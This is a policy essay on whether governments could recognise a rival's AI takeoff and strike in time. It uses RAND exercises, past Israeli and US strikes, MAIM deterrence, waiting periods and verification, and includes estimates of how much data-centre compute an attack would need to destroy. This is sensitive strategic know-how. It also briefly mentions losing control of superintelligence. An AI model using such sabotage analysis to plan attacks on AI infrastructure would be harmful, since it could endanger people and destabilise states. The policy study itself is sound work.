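No government has yet had to judge whether a rival's takeoff has begun, but the research organisation RAND has had people rehearse a similar judgement in its "Day After AGI" exercises. According to a RAND report on another scenario in the series, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the senior group in the US National Security Council that advises the president. They diagnose a crisis, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response. Girven, a RAND researcher, writes that the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

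*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a two-turn scenario called Two Moonshots. It opens with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its AI has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

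Before participants could judge the danger, they had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. The company's claim should have been easier to check than China's timetable, since the company was American and wanted help, although it also had a reason to exaggerate. A foreign government assessing the same company would have had less information, unless it had good spies.

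As with Syria in 2007, participants who had the same evidence gave opposing advice. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each meant by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's programme or speed up America's. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

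Many participants also proposed helping American companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to government data, including classified data. A government that believes a rival is about to take off might therefore respond by speeding up its own AI development, and consider an attack only later or not at all.

The exercise is better evidence about confirming a takeoff than about recognising one, because the organisers supplied the warning. Real analysts would have to pick out such a warning from many other reports and persuade their superiors to read it. A two-hour session also cannot show whether officials would settle their disagreements if they had several weeks.

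### Whether a takeoff would go unnoticed

Delaney gives arguments on both sides of whether China would notice a takeoff in the United States. The main argument that it would is that AI progress has been fairly steady, so a sharp acceleration would stand out. China also has strong reasons to spy on American developers and the means to do it. A very fast takeoff might still surprise China, and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond.

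Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that intelligence agencies routinely watch rivals' technology, so the spying can start before anyone believes in superintelligence. They also suggest a threshold for disrupting a rival's project, arguing that this would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help.

David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks research automated to that degree could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would make the threshold useless as a warning. They reply that most projections say this would take months to years. Recent forecasts mostly support them, though none rules out a much faster takeoff.

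It may also be hard to tell when AI has crossed the threshold. Delaney calls even self-improvement a fuzzy and continuous process. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete doubled between March and October 2026, but there was no obvious day on which research became automated.

Leaders may also see the evidence and not believe what it implies. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. That may be true, but leaders, not analysts, would decide whether to strike. Photographs from inside Syria's reactor settled the argument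 among Israel's intelligence chiefs. Leaders judging a rival's AI would have to predict what it could do in six months' time, which no photograph could show.

Wildeford and Delaney also argue that leaders would have to be very sure superintelligence would give their rival military dominance before they risked a war to stop it, and that they could not learn this by spying on the work as it happens. They see building nuclear weapons as a much clearer threshold.

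Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without defining what would qualify, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable answer about deterrence, but it does not help with timing, because a government with a vague threshold must still decide at some point whether its rival has crossed it.

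Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND doubt, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that the day of a rival's takeoff would ever be obvious. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to become usable power. If so, foreign governments would see plenty of progress but no moment at which an attack made sense, which he thinks should calm them. His argument is weakest on timescale, because AI systems doing research many times faster than humans might take all those steps in a few months.

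The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different stages of the decision. A government could learn from steady trends and espionage that a rival was speeding up, which is enough for recognition. Mazarr and his colleagues mainly describe the difficulty of confirmation, the stage when leaders have to accept that the acceleration threatens their country.

### False alarms

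A government that fears missing a takeoff can lower its standard of proof, but it will then see takeoffs that aren't happening. Rehman and colleagues warn that two countries watching each other with this fear could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China are both prone to fail when they try to observe each other's most advanced work. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could lead states to escalate early or by mistake. They blame the race to superintelligence itself, and think agreed ways to check each other's projects would reduce the danger.

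A made-up example shows how hard it is to avoid both missed takeoffs and false alarms. Suppose a government suspects 100 times that a rival's takeoff has begun, and is right ten times. If it acts on early signs, it might catch nine of the ten takeoffs in time but also raise nine false alarms in the other 90 cases, so half of its alarms would be false. If it waits for stronger evidence, it might raise only two false alarms but catch only five takeoffs in time. Real takeoffs may be much rarer than this. If only one of the 100 suspicions were correct and the government acted on early signs with the same error rates, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

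A government that acts too late might lose its independence for good if AI can confer a decisive advantage, but attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a false alarm might start a catastrophic war. If James Fearon is right that AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, even a correct report of a takeoff would be a poor reason for one nuclear power to attack another.

A false alarm can also slow the response to the next warning. The United States was cautious about Syria's reactor in 2007 partly because its case for invading Iraq in 2003 had been mistaken.

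### Warning from the companies themselves

AI companies now publish some of the evidence that a foreign intelligence service would otherwise have to steal. Kreps argues in the collection that the most dangerous period is when states are guessing about each other's progress. She thinks publishing test results and information about models and computing power would help rivals keep their expectations realistic.

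By December 2026 governments could read a good deal about AI progress, including reports from Anthropic and METR of faster progress at Anthropic. OpenAI warns in a paper that AI is "already becoming capable enough to begin disrupting the foundations of international stability". Any government that reads these publications and takes them seriously has had its first warning about American AI, and has probably completed the recognition stage.

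Less information of this kind is available about Chinese developers. Americans can download many of their best models for free and test what they can do, but these tests do not reveal how much of the research behind a model was done by AI, or how soon the next one will come.

Company disclosures have other weaknesses as a warning system. They are often voluntary, so a company could stop publishing just as a takeoff began, or its government could tell it to. They also take time to prepare. In the 11 weeks that METR spent studying Anthropic, a company moving at four times the normal pace would make about ten months of ordinary progress. Companies can also withhold the most useful evidence, as Anthropic did.

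Foreign officials have reason to doubt what they read about AGI because, as Mueller points out, AI companies attract investment by making it sound transformative. A sceptical government could therefore dismiss a true warning, and a nervous one could believe an exaggerated claim.

Figures reported honestly may still be too imprecise to act on. METR's range of estimates for Anthropic is so wide that a foreign leader could conclude from it that they have either decades or little more than a year to act.

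## Comparing the two timelines, with numbers

Israel and the United States carried out the five preventive or partly preventive strikes whose timing is best documented. The table compares four time intervals for each strike.

| Clock starts at | Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Israel on Syria, 2007 | Israel on Iran, June 2025 | US on Iran, June 2025 | US on Iran, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence | About 6½ years | 12 to 15 months | 9 to 12 months | 1½ to 2½ years | 2 to 3 months |
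| Confirmation | About 26 months | 182 days | 19 to 23 weeks | About 5 weeks | Unknown |
| Approval in principle | 31 to 34 weeks | Less than a day | 2½ to 6½ months | 4 days | 31 hours to 17 days |
| Final order | 2 days | 6 to 8 hours | Less than 7 hours | Less than 7 hours | Less than 10 hours |

The later attacks mostly took less time, but this is weak evidence that governments have become faster. By 2025 Israel and the United States had been studying Iran for decades, and the 2026 attack came only eight months after the previous one. An average of the five attacks would also mean little, because only two governments carried them out and three were on the same country. The table can't be used to estimate how long China would take.

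Only the bottom row is consistent, with every attack following the final order within two days. That delay is very short compared with a takeoff lasting months, so whether a government could act in time depends on what it does before the final order.

### The fit test

A strike comes in time if recognition, confirmation, planning, approval and execution together, allowing for their overlap, take less than the window.

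The economist Gan (2026) applies the same form of test to a different problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In Gan's model, two countries have agreed to pause AI development and the one that is behind secretly resumes. The leader has to detect this and restart its own programme before the other country catches up, so the detection and implementation delays together must be shorter than the catch-up time. Gan's worked example sets the implementation delay to zero, which assumes a government can act immediately, whereas Israel took six months to act in 2007.

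In the model, the time available to respond can also shrink while the gap between the two countries stays the same. Both countries keep adding computers during the pause, so a country that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it cheated a year later and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. A government that needed 182 days to respond would be in time if the cheating began at the start or after one year, but about a week late if it began after two.

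The comparisons below use the earlier illustrative windows of 3.3, 10 and 30 months, for a leader that needs a 36-month lead and advances at ten, four or two times its rival's pace. All three fall in the moderate range of the scale that Sarma and colleagues take from Nick Bostrom, where a moderate takeoff lasts months to years and a fast one lasts minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, even a government that had only the final order left to give might act too late.

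### Four governments and three windows

| Government | Time needed | 3.3-month window | 10-month window | 30-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, with proof on the first day | 6 months | 2.7 months late | 4 months to spare | 24 months to spare |
| Prepared and convinced | 9 days | 3 months to spare | 9.7 months to spare | 29.7 months to spare |
| Prepared, but needs 3 months to believe the evidence | 3.3 months | About a day to spare | 6.7 months to spare | 26.7 months to spare |
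| Unprepared, without proof at first | 12 to 15 months | 9 to 12 months late | 2 to 5 months late | 15 to 18 months to spare |

The unprepared governments are modeled on Israel in 2007, which had a capable air force but no plan for attacking Syria's reactor. It struck six months after Olmert saw proof, in photographs from inside the building. Six months is optimistic for AI, because a government facing a takeoff would need equally convincing evidence on the first day of the window. The last row counts from when Israel first noticed the building, and by that measure the government also misses the ten-month window.

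The estimate for prepared governments is based on the United States, which bombed Iran in June 2025, nine days after Israel began the war. This figure is also generous to governments, because it leaves out years of preparation and Israel's attacks on Iran's air defences. If a government had made the same preparations but its leaders took three months to accept the evidence, it would need about 100 days. The shortest window lasts about 101 days, so a weekend's delay would make the strike too late.

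The time to spare is also the longest a government can take to notice the takeoff and still act in time. A government that waited for a study as long as METR's 11-week study at Anthropic before doing anything else would have a little over three weeks left in the shortest window. That would be enough for a prepared government only if the study convinced its leaders at once.

If progress accelerates, warnings are likely to come late. In Gan's example of an 18-month takeoff, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from automated coding to surpassing human scientists in every field, and only about three months to get the rest of the way. A government that became alarmed at the halfway point would be too late if it needed six months to act, or three months to believe what it saw.

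Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more confident that rivals would act in time. They write that a state seeking an AI monopoly must assume competitors will disable its project before it nears completion. But they also describe a tenfold speed-up that would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The 3.3-month window assumes that same pace, and only the prepared and convinced government has a comfortable margin within it. Their confidence is easier to defend for covert sabotage and cyberattacks, because a state might be willing to start those before it had proof. They think such attacks would probably make air strikes unnecessary.

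### Why past decisions are an uncertain guide

Governments tend to use the time they have to decide. Israel bombed Osirak about three and a half weeks before the reactor's earliest possible start date in Israeli intelligence reports. Olmert told Bush that Syria's reactor had to be gone by late August or early September, and Israel destroyed it on 6 September. In 2026 Trump gave the final order 22 minutes before the deadline his top general had set. These leaders had reason to wait, because it gave them time to negotiate, win over colleagues or improve the plan.

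The record therefore overstates the shortest possible time, perhaps by a lot. Israel's forces were ready to attack Syria's reactor in about half the time Israel took to strike. If the unprepared government that has proof on the first day could also halve its time, it would strike in about three months, roughly ten days before even the shortest window closed.

There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, a deadline may partly reflect when leaders expect to be ready. Barak had asked for new plans by 1 September 2007, so Israel may have struck that month both because a better plan was available and because the reactor was nearly finished. Second, Trump decided within nine days in June 2025, although Iran had not forced a date on him.

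The record also makes governments look faster than they are, because a table of completed strikes leaves out the strikes that governments considered but never carried out. Of the 11 peacetime cases counted earlier from Fuhrmann's history, four led to a strike, and only Israel's attack on Syria came within 30 months of the first serious consideration. Israel took about four years to strike Osirak, and Israel and the United States each took more than a decade to strike Iran.

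These two errors do not cancel out, because they affect different estimates. The first makes a government that will attack look slower than it could be, while the second makes governments in general look more likely to attack than they are. A strike may therefore be unlikely, but if one happens, it could come sooner than the historical times suggest.

### How AI projects differ from reactors

A large AI programme is spread over many sites, so deciding to strike it takes longer. Planning would be closer to Israel's six months of work on its Iran campaign than to preparing a raid on one building. Leaders would also find such a strike harder to approve. Hendrycks and colleagues put a large attack on many data centres on the top rung of their escalation ladder, above attacks on individual ones.

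The number of sites is still limited. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A leader probably could not move its computers underground during a takeoff, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect burying a data centre to add several years to its construction.

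**A rival's nuclear weapons** mainly make a government unlikely to approve a strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a nuclear-armed rival. They add that either might still risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how strongly retaliation raises the bar for a nuclear first strike. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least:

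(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. To justify an attack, the prize must be worth about 12 if π is 90 per cent, but 910 if π is 10 per cent. An attack on data centres would leave the rival's nuclear weapons untouched, so π would be close to zero. The attacker would have to rely on the rival choosing not to use them.

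The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, assuming that the winner would dominate the loser too completely to fear retaliation. A country planning a strike would still have reason to fear it, because its rival could retaliate before anyone had won the race.

Fear of retaliation could also lengthen the decision. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time for negotiation before a wider war. Each step would take time, and a government with only 3.3 months might have to skip some.

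A preventive strike on AI may have no clear deadline like the day a reactor starts up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over today's systems but not over systems only slightly behind it. If so, there would be no single advance that a rival had to prevent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the level of intelligence needed for such an advantage as an open question.

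Without a known deadline, the decision takes longer, because nobody can prove to a minister who wants to wait another month that a month would be too long. If decisions expand to fill the time available, this one could continue until after the chance to strike had passed.

Delaney notes that many independent companies make the key decisions about AI in the United States. A foreign government would have to judge whether a company's progress was part of a national bid for dominance or ordinary business, so it would take longer to confirm a threat.

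Private ownership probably does more to make a government unlikely to approve a strike. Delaney considers military strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside accepted behaviour, and thinks China might not change its policy in time even if it had good reason to. But strategic thinking can change quickly, and Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The American attack of June 2025 likewise followed an ally's decision to go to war.

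Iraq never rebuilt Osirak, but a company that kept copies of its best AI could resume work on whatever computers it had left. Gan's model, which can be used to estimate roughly how fast, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used for research. A leader that lost three-quarters of its research computers would therefore still work at half its former speed. If it had been advancing four times as fast as its rival, it would still be advancing twice as fast.

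On the same assumption, slowing that leader to its rival's pace would mean destroying about 94 per cent of its research computers, or 99 per cent for a leader ten times as fast. Gan assumed the square-root relationship rather than measuring it, and the disruption of an attack would slow the leader further. Even so, a strike late in a takeoff might only delay a decisive advantage, so the window for preventing one could close well before the leader had it.

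### Which stage decides the result

| Stage | Range of times in the record | Can a government complete it before a takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A few months (Israel and Syria's reactor) to about 3 years (the United States and the same reactor) | Mostly |
| Confirmation | 2 months (the United States and Syria's reactor) to never (Iran, 2025) | No |
| Planning | Less than a day (repeating a strike) to about 6 months (a new campaign) | Mostly |
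| Approval | About a day (the United States, 2026) to 8 months (Israel, 1980–81) | Partly |
| Execution | Hours to 2 days | No |

Carrying out a strike takes too little time to determine whether a government can act within any of the three windows. Planning can take too long when a government lacks suitable weapons. Israel waited almost three years for its first F-16s, longer than even the 30-month window. But a government can buy weapons and write plans before a takeoff begins. Approval took eight months in Israel's slowest case, partly because its leaders thought they had time.

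Whether a government can strike in time most often depends on how long confirmation takes, because the evidence it needs may not exist until the takeoff is under way. In the shortest window, three months of doubt would use up almost all of a prepared government's spare time. An unprepared government could meet a ten-month window if it had proof at the start, but not if it first spent as long as Israel did on recognition and confirmation. Even with that delay, if preparation cut the time it needed after getting proof to nine days, it would strike six to nine and a half months after the first evidence, just inside the window.

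Leaders can also attack without completing confirmation, as Israel and the United States did in June 2025, so this stage takes time only when leaders insist on it. Neither Syria nor Iran could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Leaders facing a nuclear-armed rival would probably demand more proof than Trump did, so three months of doubt may be an underestimate for them.

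## Shortening the decision or lengthening the time available

A government that expects to be too slow for an AI takeoff can prepare to decide faster, try to secure earlier warning and a slower takeoff, or try to make a strike less attractive to everyone. Some of these measures work against each other. For example, protecting data centres makes attacking them less tempting, but a worried rival might attack before the protection is finished.

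### Deciding faster

Contingency plans would probably save the most time. Delaney lists war plans for halting a rival's AI project among the measures that supporters of MAIM might want, because leaders could decide to act very suddenly. In the earlier comparison, a government needed nine days when it was prepared and its leaders already believed the evidence, while an unprepared government with proof needed six months. Participants in another RAND exercise also wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*.

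But a plan does little to speed up the decision if leaders still doubt the danger, and such doubt is the most common reason governments act late. A rival that discovered the plan might also hide its AI project or accelerate it.

Having fewer people decide has the same limitation. In June 2025 Trump could approve an attack within days because nobody else had to agree. But in 2007, when only a handful of officials worked out Bush's options on Syria's reactor, the American government still took 86 days to decide, partly because it was checking the evidence.

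AI could speed up the paperwork of military planning. American war plans have run to more than 1,000 pages, and language models could draft and check such documents quickly. How much time this would save is unclear, and an earlier American reform that relied on new planning software fell far short of its targets. AI also cannot supply missing aircraft or get a neighbour to open its airspace. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military use AI for purposes such as deception and cyber resilience, which would help it fight but not necessarily decide sooner. Better deception could slow a rival's decision, since the rival's analysts would need longer to rule out a trick.

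### What haste costs

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the participants whose advice meant bypassing normal procedures were those who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage. Predd and colleagues found that this expectation also affected how seriously participants considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. A government might therefore be most inclined to skip its checks when considering its riskiest options.

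*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) refers to many occasions during the Cold War when American or Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack. None of these reports led to a nuclear war. A false missile warning also becomes obvious within the hour, when no missile lands. No comparable event would expose a false report of an AI takeoff, so leaders might believe it for months.

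Some checks are quick enough to keep. Each of the two outside reviews of the evidence on Syria's reactor took a week or less. A prepared government would have time for a week-long review even in the 3.3-month window, unless its leaders had already taken three months to decide.

### Slowing AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI to improve more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined possible legislation that includes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

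Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors to keep pace with competitors.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time such waits would gain. The table gives the median results, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

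| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Extra time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.5 to 3 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. The estimate for the shorter wait assumes that the wait continues throughout the takeoff. Postponing one training run by six weeks gains much less, only two or three days in the takeoff model, because other research continues.

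If the waits lengthened the window for a strike by the amounts in the last column, the longer wait would extend the shortest window from 3.3 months to between 4.8 and 6.3 months. An unprepared government that had proof on the first day and needed six months would then be between five weeks late and nine days early, instead of 2.7 months late. The 14-day wait would matter most to a prepared government that needed three months to believe the evidence, giving it about two weeks to spare instead of a day. These figures are rough because Lifland's two milestones do not mark the start and end of the window.

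The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that self-improving AI would need six more generations of models to become extremely capable. A 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is far too short for that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Their disagreement is partly about China, because a pause adds years only if China agrees to one too.

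Governments might also waste the extra time. Past leaders tended to deliberate until shortly before their deadline, so a later deadline could prolong the deliberation. But it would also leave more time for a settlement, such as the one that replaced a planned American strike on Syria in 2013.

### Verification and shared warning

Verification would help governments confirm whether a takeoff is happening, a step that waiting periods and war plans do not shorten. It could also stop a government from attacking over a takeoff that was not happening. Delaney recommends researching verification whether or not one favours MAIM, because a state that cannot check whether its rival is complying with an agreement is under pressure to break it first. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres.

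Such checks would detect a secret data centre more easily than a software breakthrough in a known one. Outside evaluators working in AI companies could learn more about software, and Anthropic has begun to give some evaluators access similar to its employees'. China would still have to trust evaluators who worked in American companies, and the United States would want equivalent access in China.

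Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements for missiles. The company said the leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubts that Anthropic's call to slow down is genuine.

The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. A hotline could help one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. It would be much less useful against a government that was hiding a takeoff.

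### The case for MAIM

Under MAIM, states would deal with the shortage of time by threatening sabotage before a rival's project became decisive. They would begin with measures much milder than air strikes. Intelligence agencies already watch rival AI projects, and cyber commands could prepare to disrupt them well before a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be tempted to attack whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. If only one country had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals, who could not rely on its promises. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. MAIM would make this danger more predictable, because governments would discuss their red lines in advance and agree on an order in which to escalate.

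They also think sabotage is practical. Leading AI projects depend on huge, hot data centres and fragile supply chains for chips, and many companies have poor security. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research. Fear of sabotage might persuade states to accept inspections they would normally refuse. Inspections could give earlier and more reliable warning than spying alone, which is the best argument for MAIM as a way to gain time.

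### Objections and replies

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that MAIM's threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also use it to block the attack, so the threat works only if the attacker can strike before then. Mazarr adds that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on neither being able to get away with it.

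Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is only a teaching aid. MAIM is meant to disrupt a project before it succeeds, so it does not need retaliation, and sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. They also argue that the threat is useful against a rival who keeps racing. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and if it also refused to negotiate, others would learn something about its intentions. That evidence would be useful but might come too late in a fast takeoff.

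*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, objects that fully automated AI research is the latest possible point at which to react. It also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises the essay describes, which it acknowledges are a limited sample, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects but still made progress, though more slowly. A delay may still be useful to a government that is short of time.

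MIRI also objects that MAIM is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's partial answer is that states can begin with their own spying and add inspections later.

MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other governments could see either one long before a takeoff, so they would have far more time. But an earlier threshold would delay some of AI's benefits, and leaders might find it harder to justify force against a chip factory, because the danger would be further away and less certain.

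### How likely MAIM is to work

Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps:

| Step | Estimated chance, if the earlier steps happen |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China takes hostile action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

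Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so the 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that this delay occurs and the United States also gives up its race.

Delaney expects most Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But the United States might move its research to protected sites, or assume that China was bluffing because it took little action after many of its past "final warnings".

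The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China takes hostile action and the United States does not back down. This would be the most dangerous outcome, although the action might be a cyberattack rather than a bombing raid. Delaney notes that the steps also affect each other, because China would be less likely to act if it expected a strong American response.

### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States reduce the fear that could prompt a strike by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It could make public promises, change how it authorises war, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. Delaney adds that these rules could require an AI to block the creation of a successor that lacks the same safeguard.

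Promises of this kind are hard to believe. A penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and more powerful. Its leaders could also change, or the same leaders could become more aggressive as they came closer to dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

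The United States could more easily convince a rival of its restraint if the rival was already unsure how dangerous American AI would be. Suppose China saw an even chance that AI could give a decisive advantage, an even chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an even chance that the United States would then use it to destroy China's independence. The overall chance of China losing its independence this way would be 12.5 per cent. If American promises and safeguards reduced only the last figure, from 50 to 20 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 5 per cent. That might be enough to prevent an attack even if China still distrusted the United States.

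### Surviving a rival's lead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes that the United States prepare to withstand dangers on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is not intended to win the race or slow it down. A government confident that it could survive a rival's lead would have less need to strike, and less need to decide quickly whether to do so.

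Mazarr makes a similar proposal that adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and formal promises not to attack the other side's AI. He would disperse, hide and defend parts of the American AI industry.

However, hiding AI facilities could make a takeoff harder to recognise, and a rival might strike before the work was complete. Resilience also offers little protection if a country loses control of its own superintelligence. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might instead build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening. The choice depends partly on whether one fears an unchecked race more than the attacks meant to stop it.

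### War to keep a monopoly

Most of these proposals assume that the country behind in AI would attack the leader. But Burdette and Demelash compared three scenarios and judged that a country would be more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, though they considered both unlikely. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

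A country defending a monopoly on AGI would face a different deadline, set by how soon its rival could catch up. If the United States reached AGI while China was three to seven months behind, and China continued at the normal pace, American leaders would have about that long to act. Theft of the American model could reduce that to almost nothing. The leading country would probably find confirmation easier, because it would know from building the technology what signs to look for.

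American promises not to misuse AI would do little to prevent this kind of attack, since the United States would be the attacker. The mutual promise not to attack AI projects that Mazarr proposes addresses it more directly. A long slowdown by the leader alone could increase the danger, because it would help the rival catch up.
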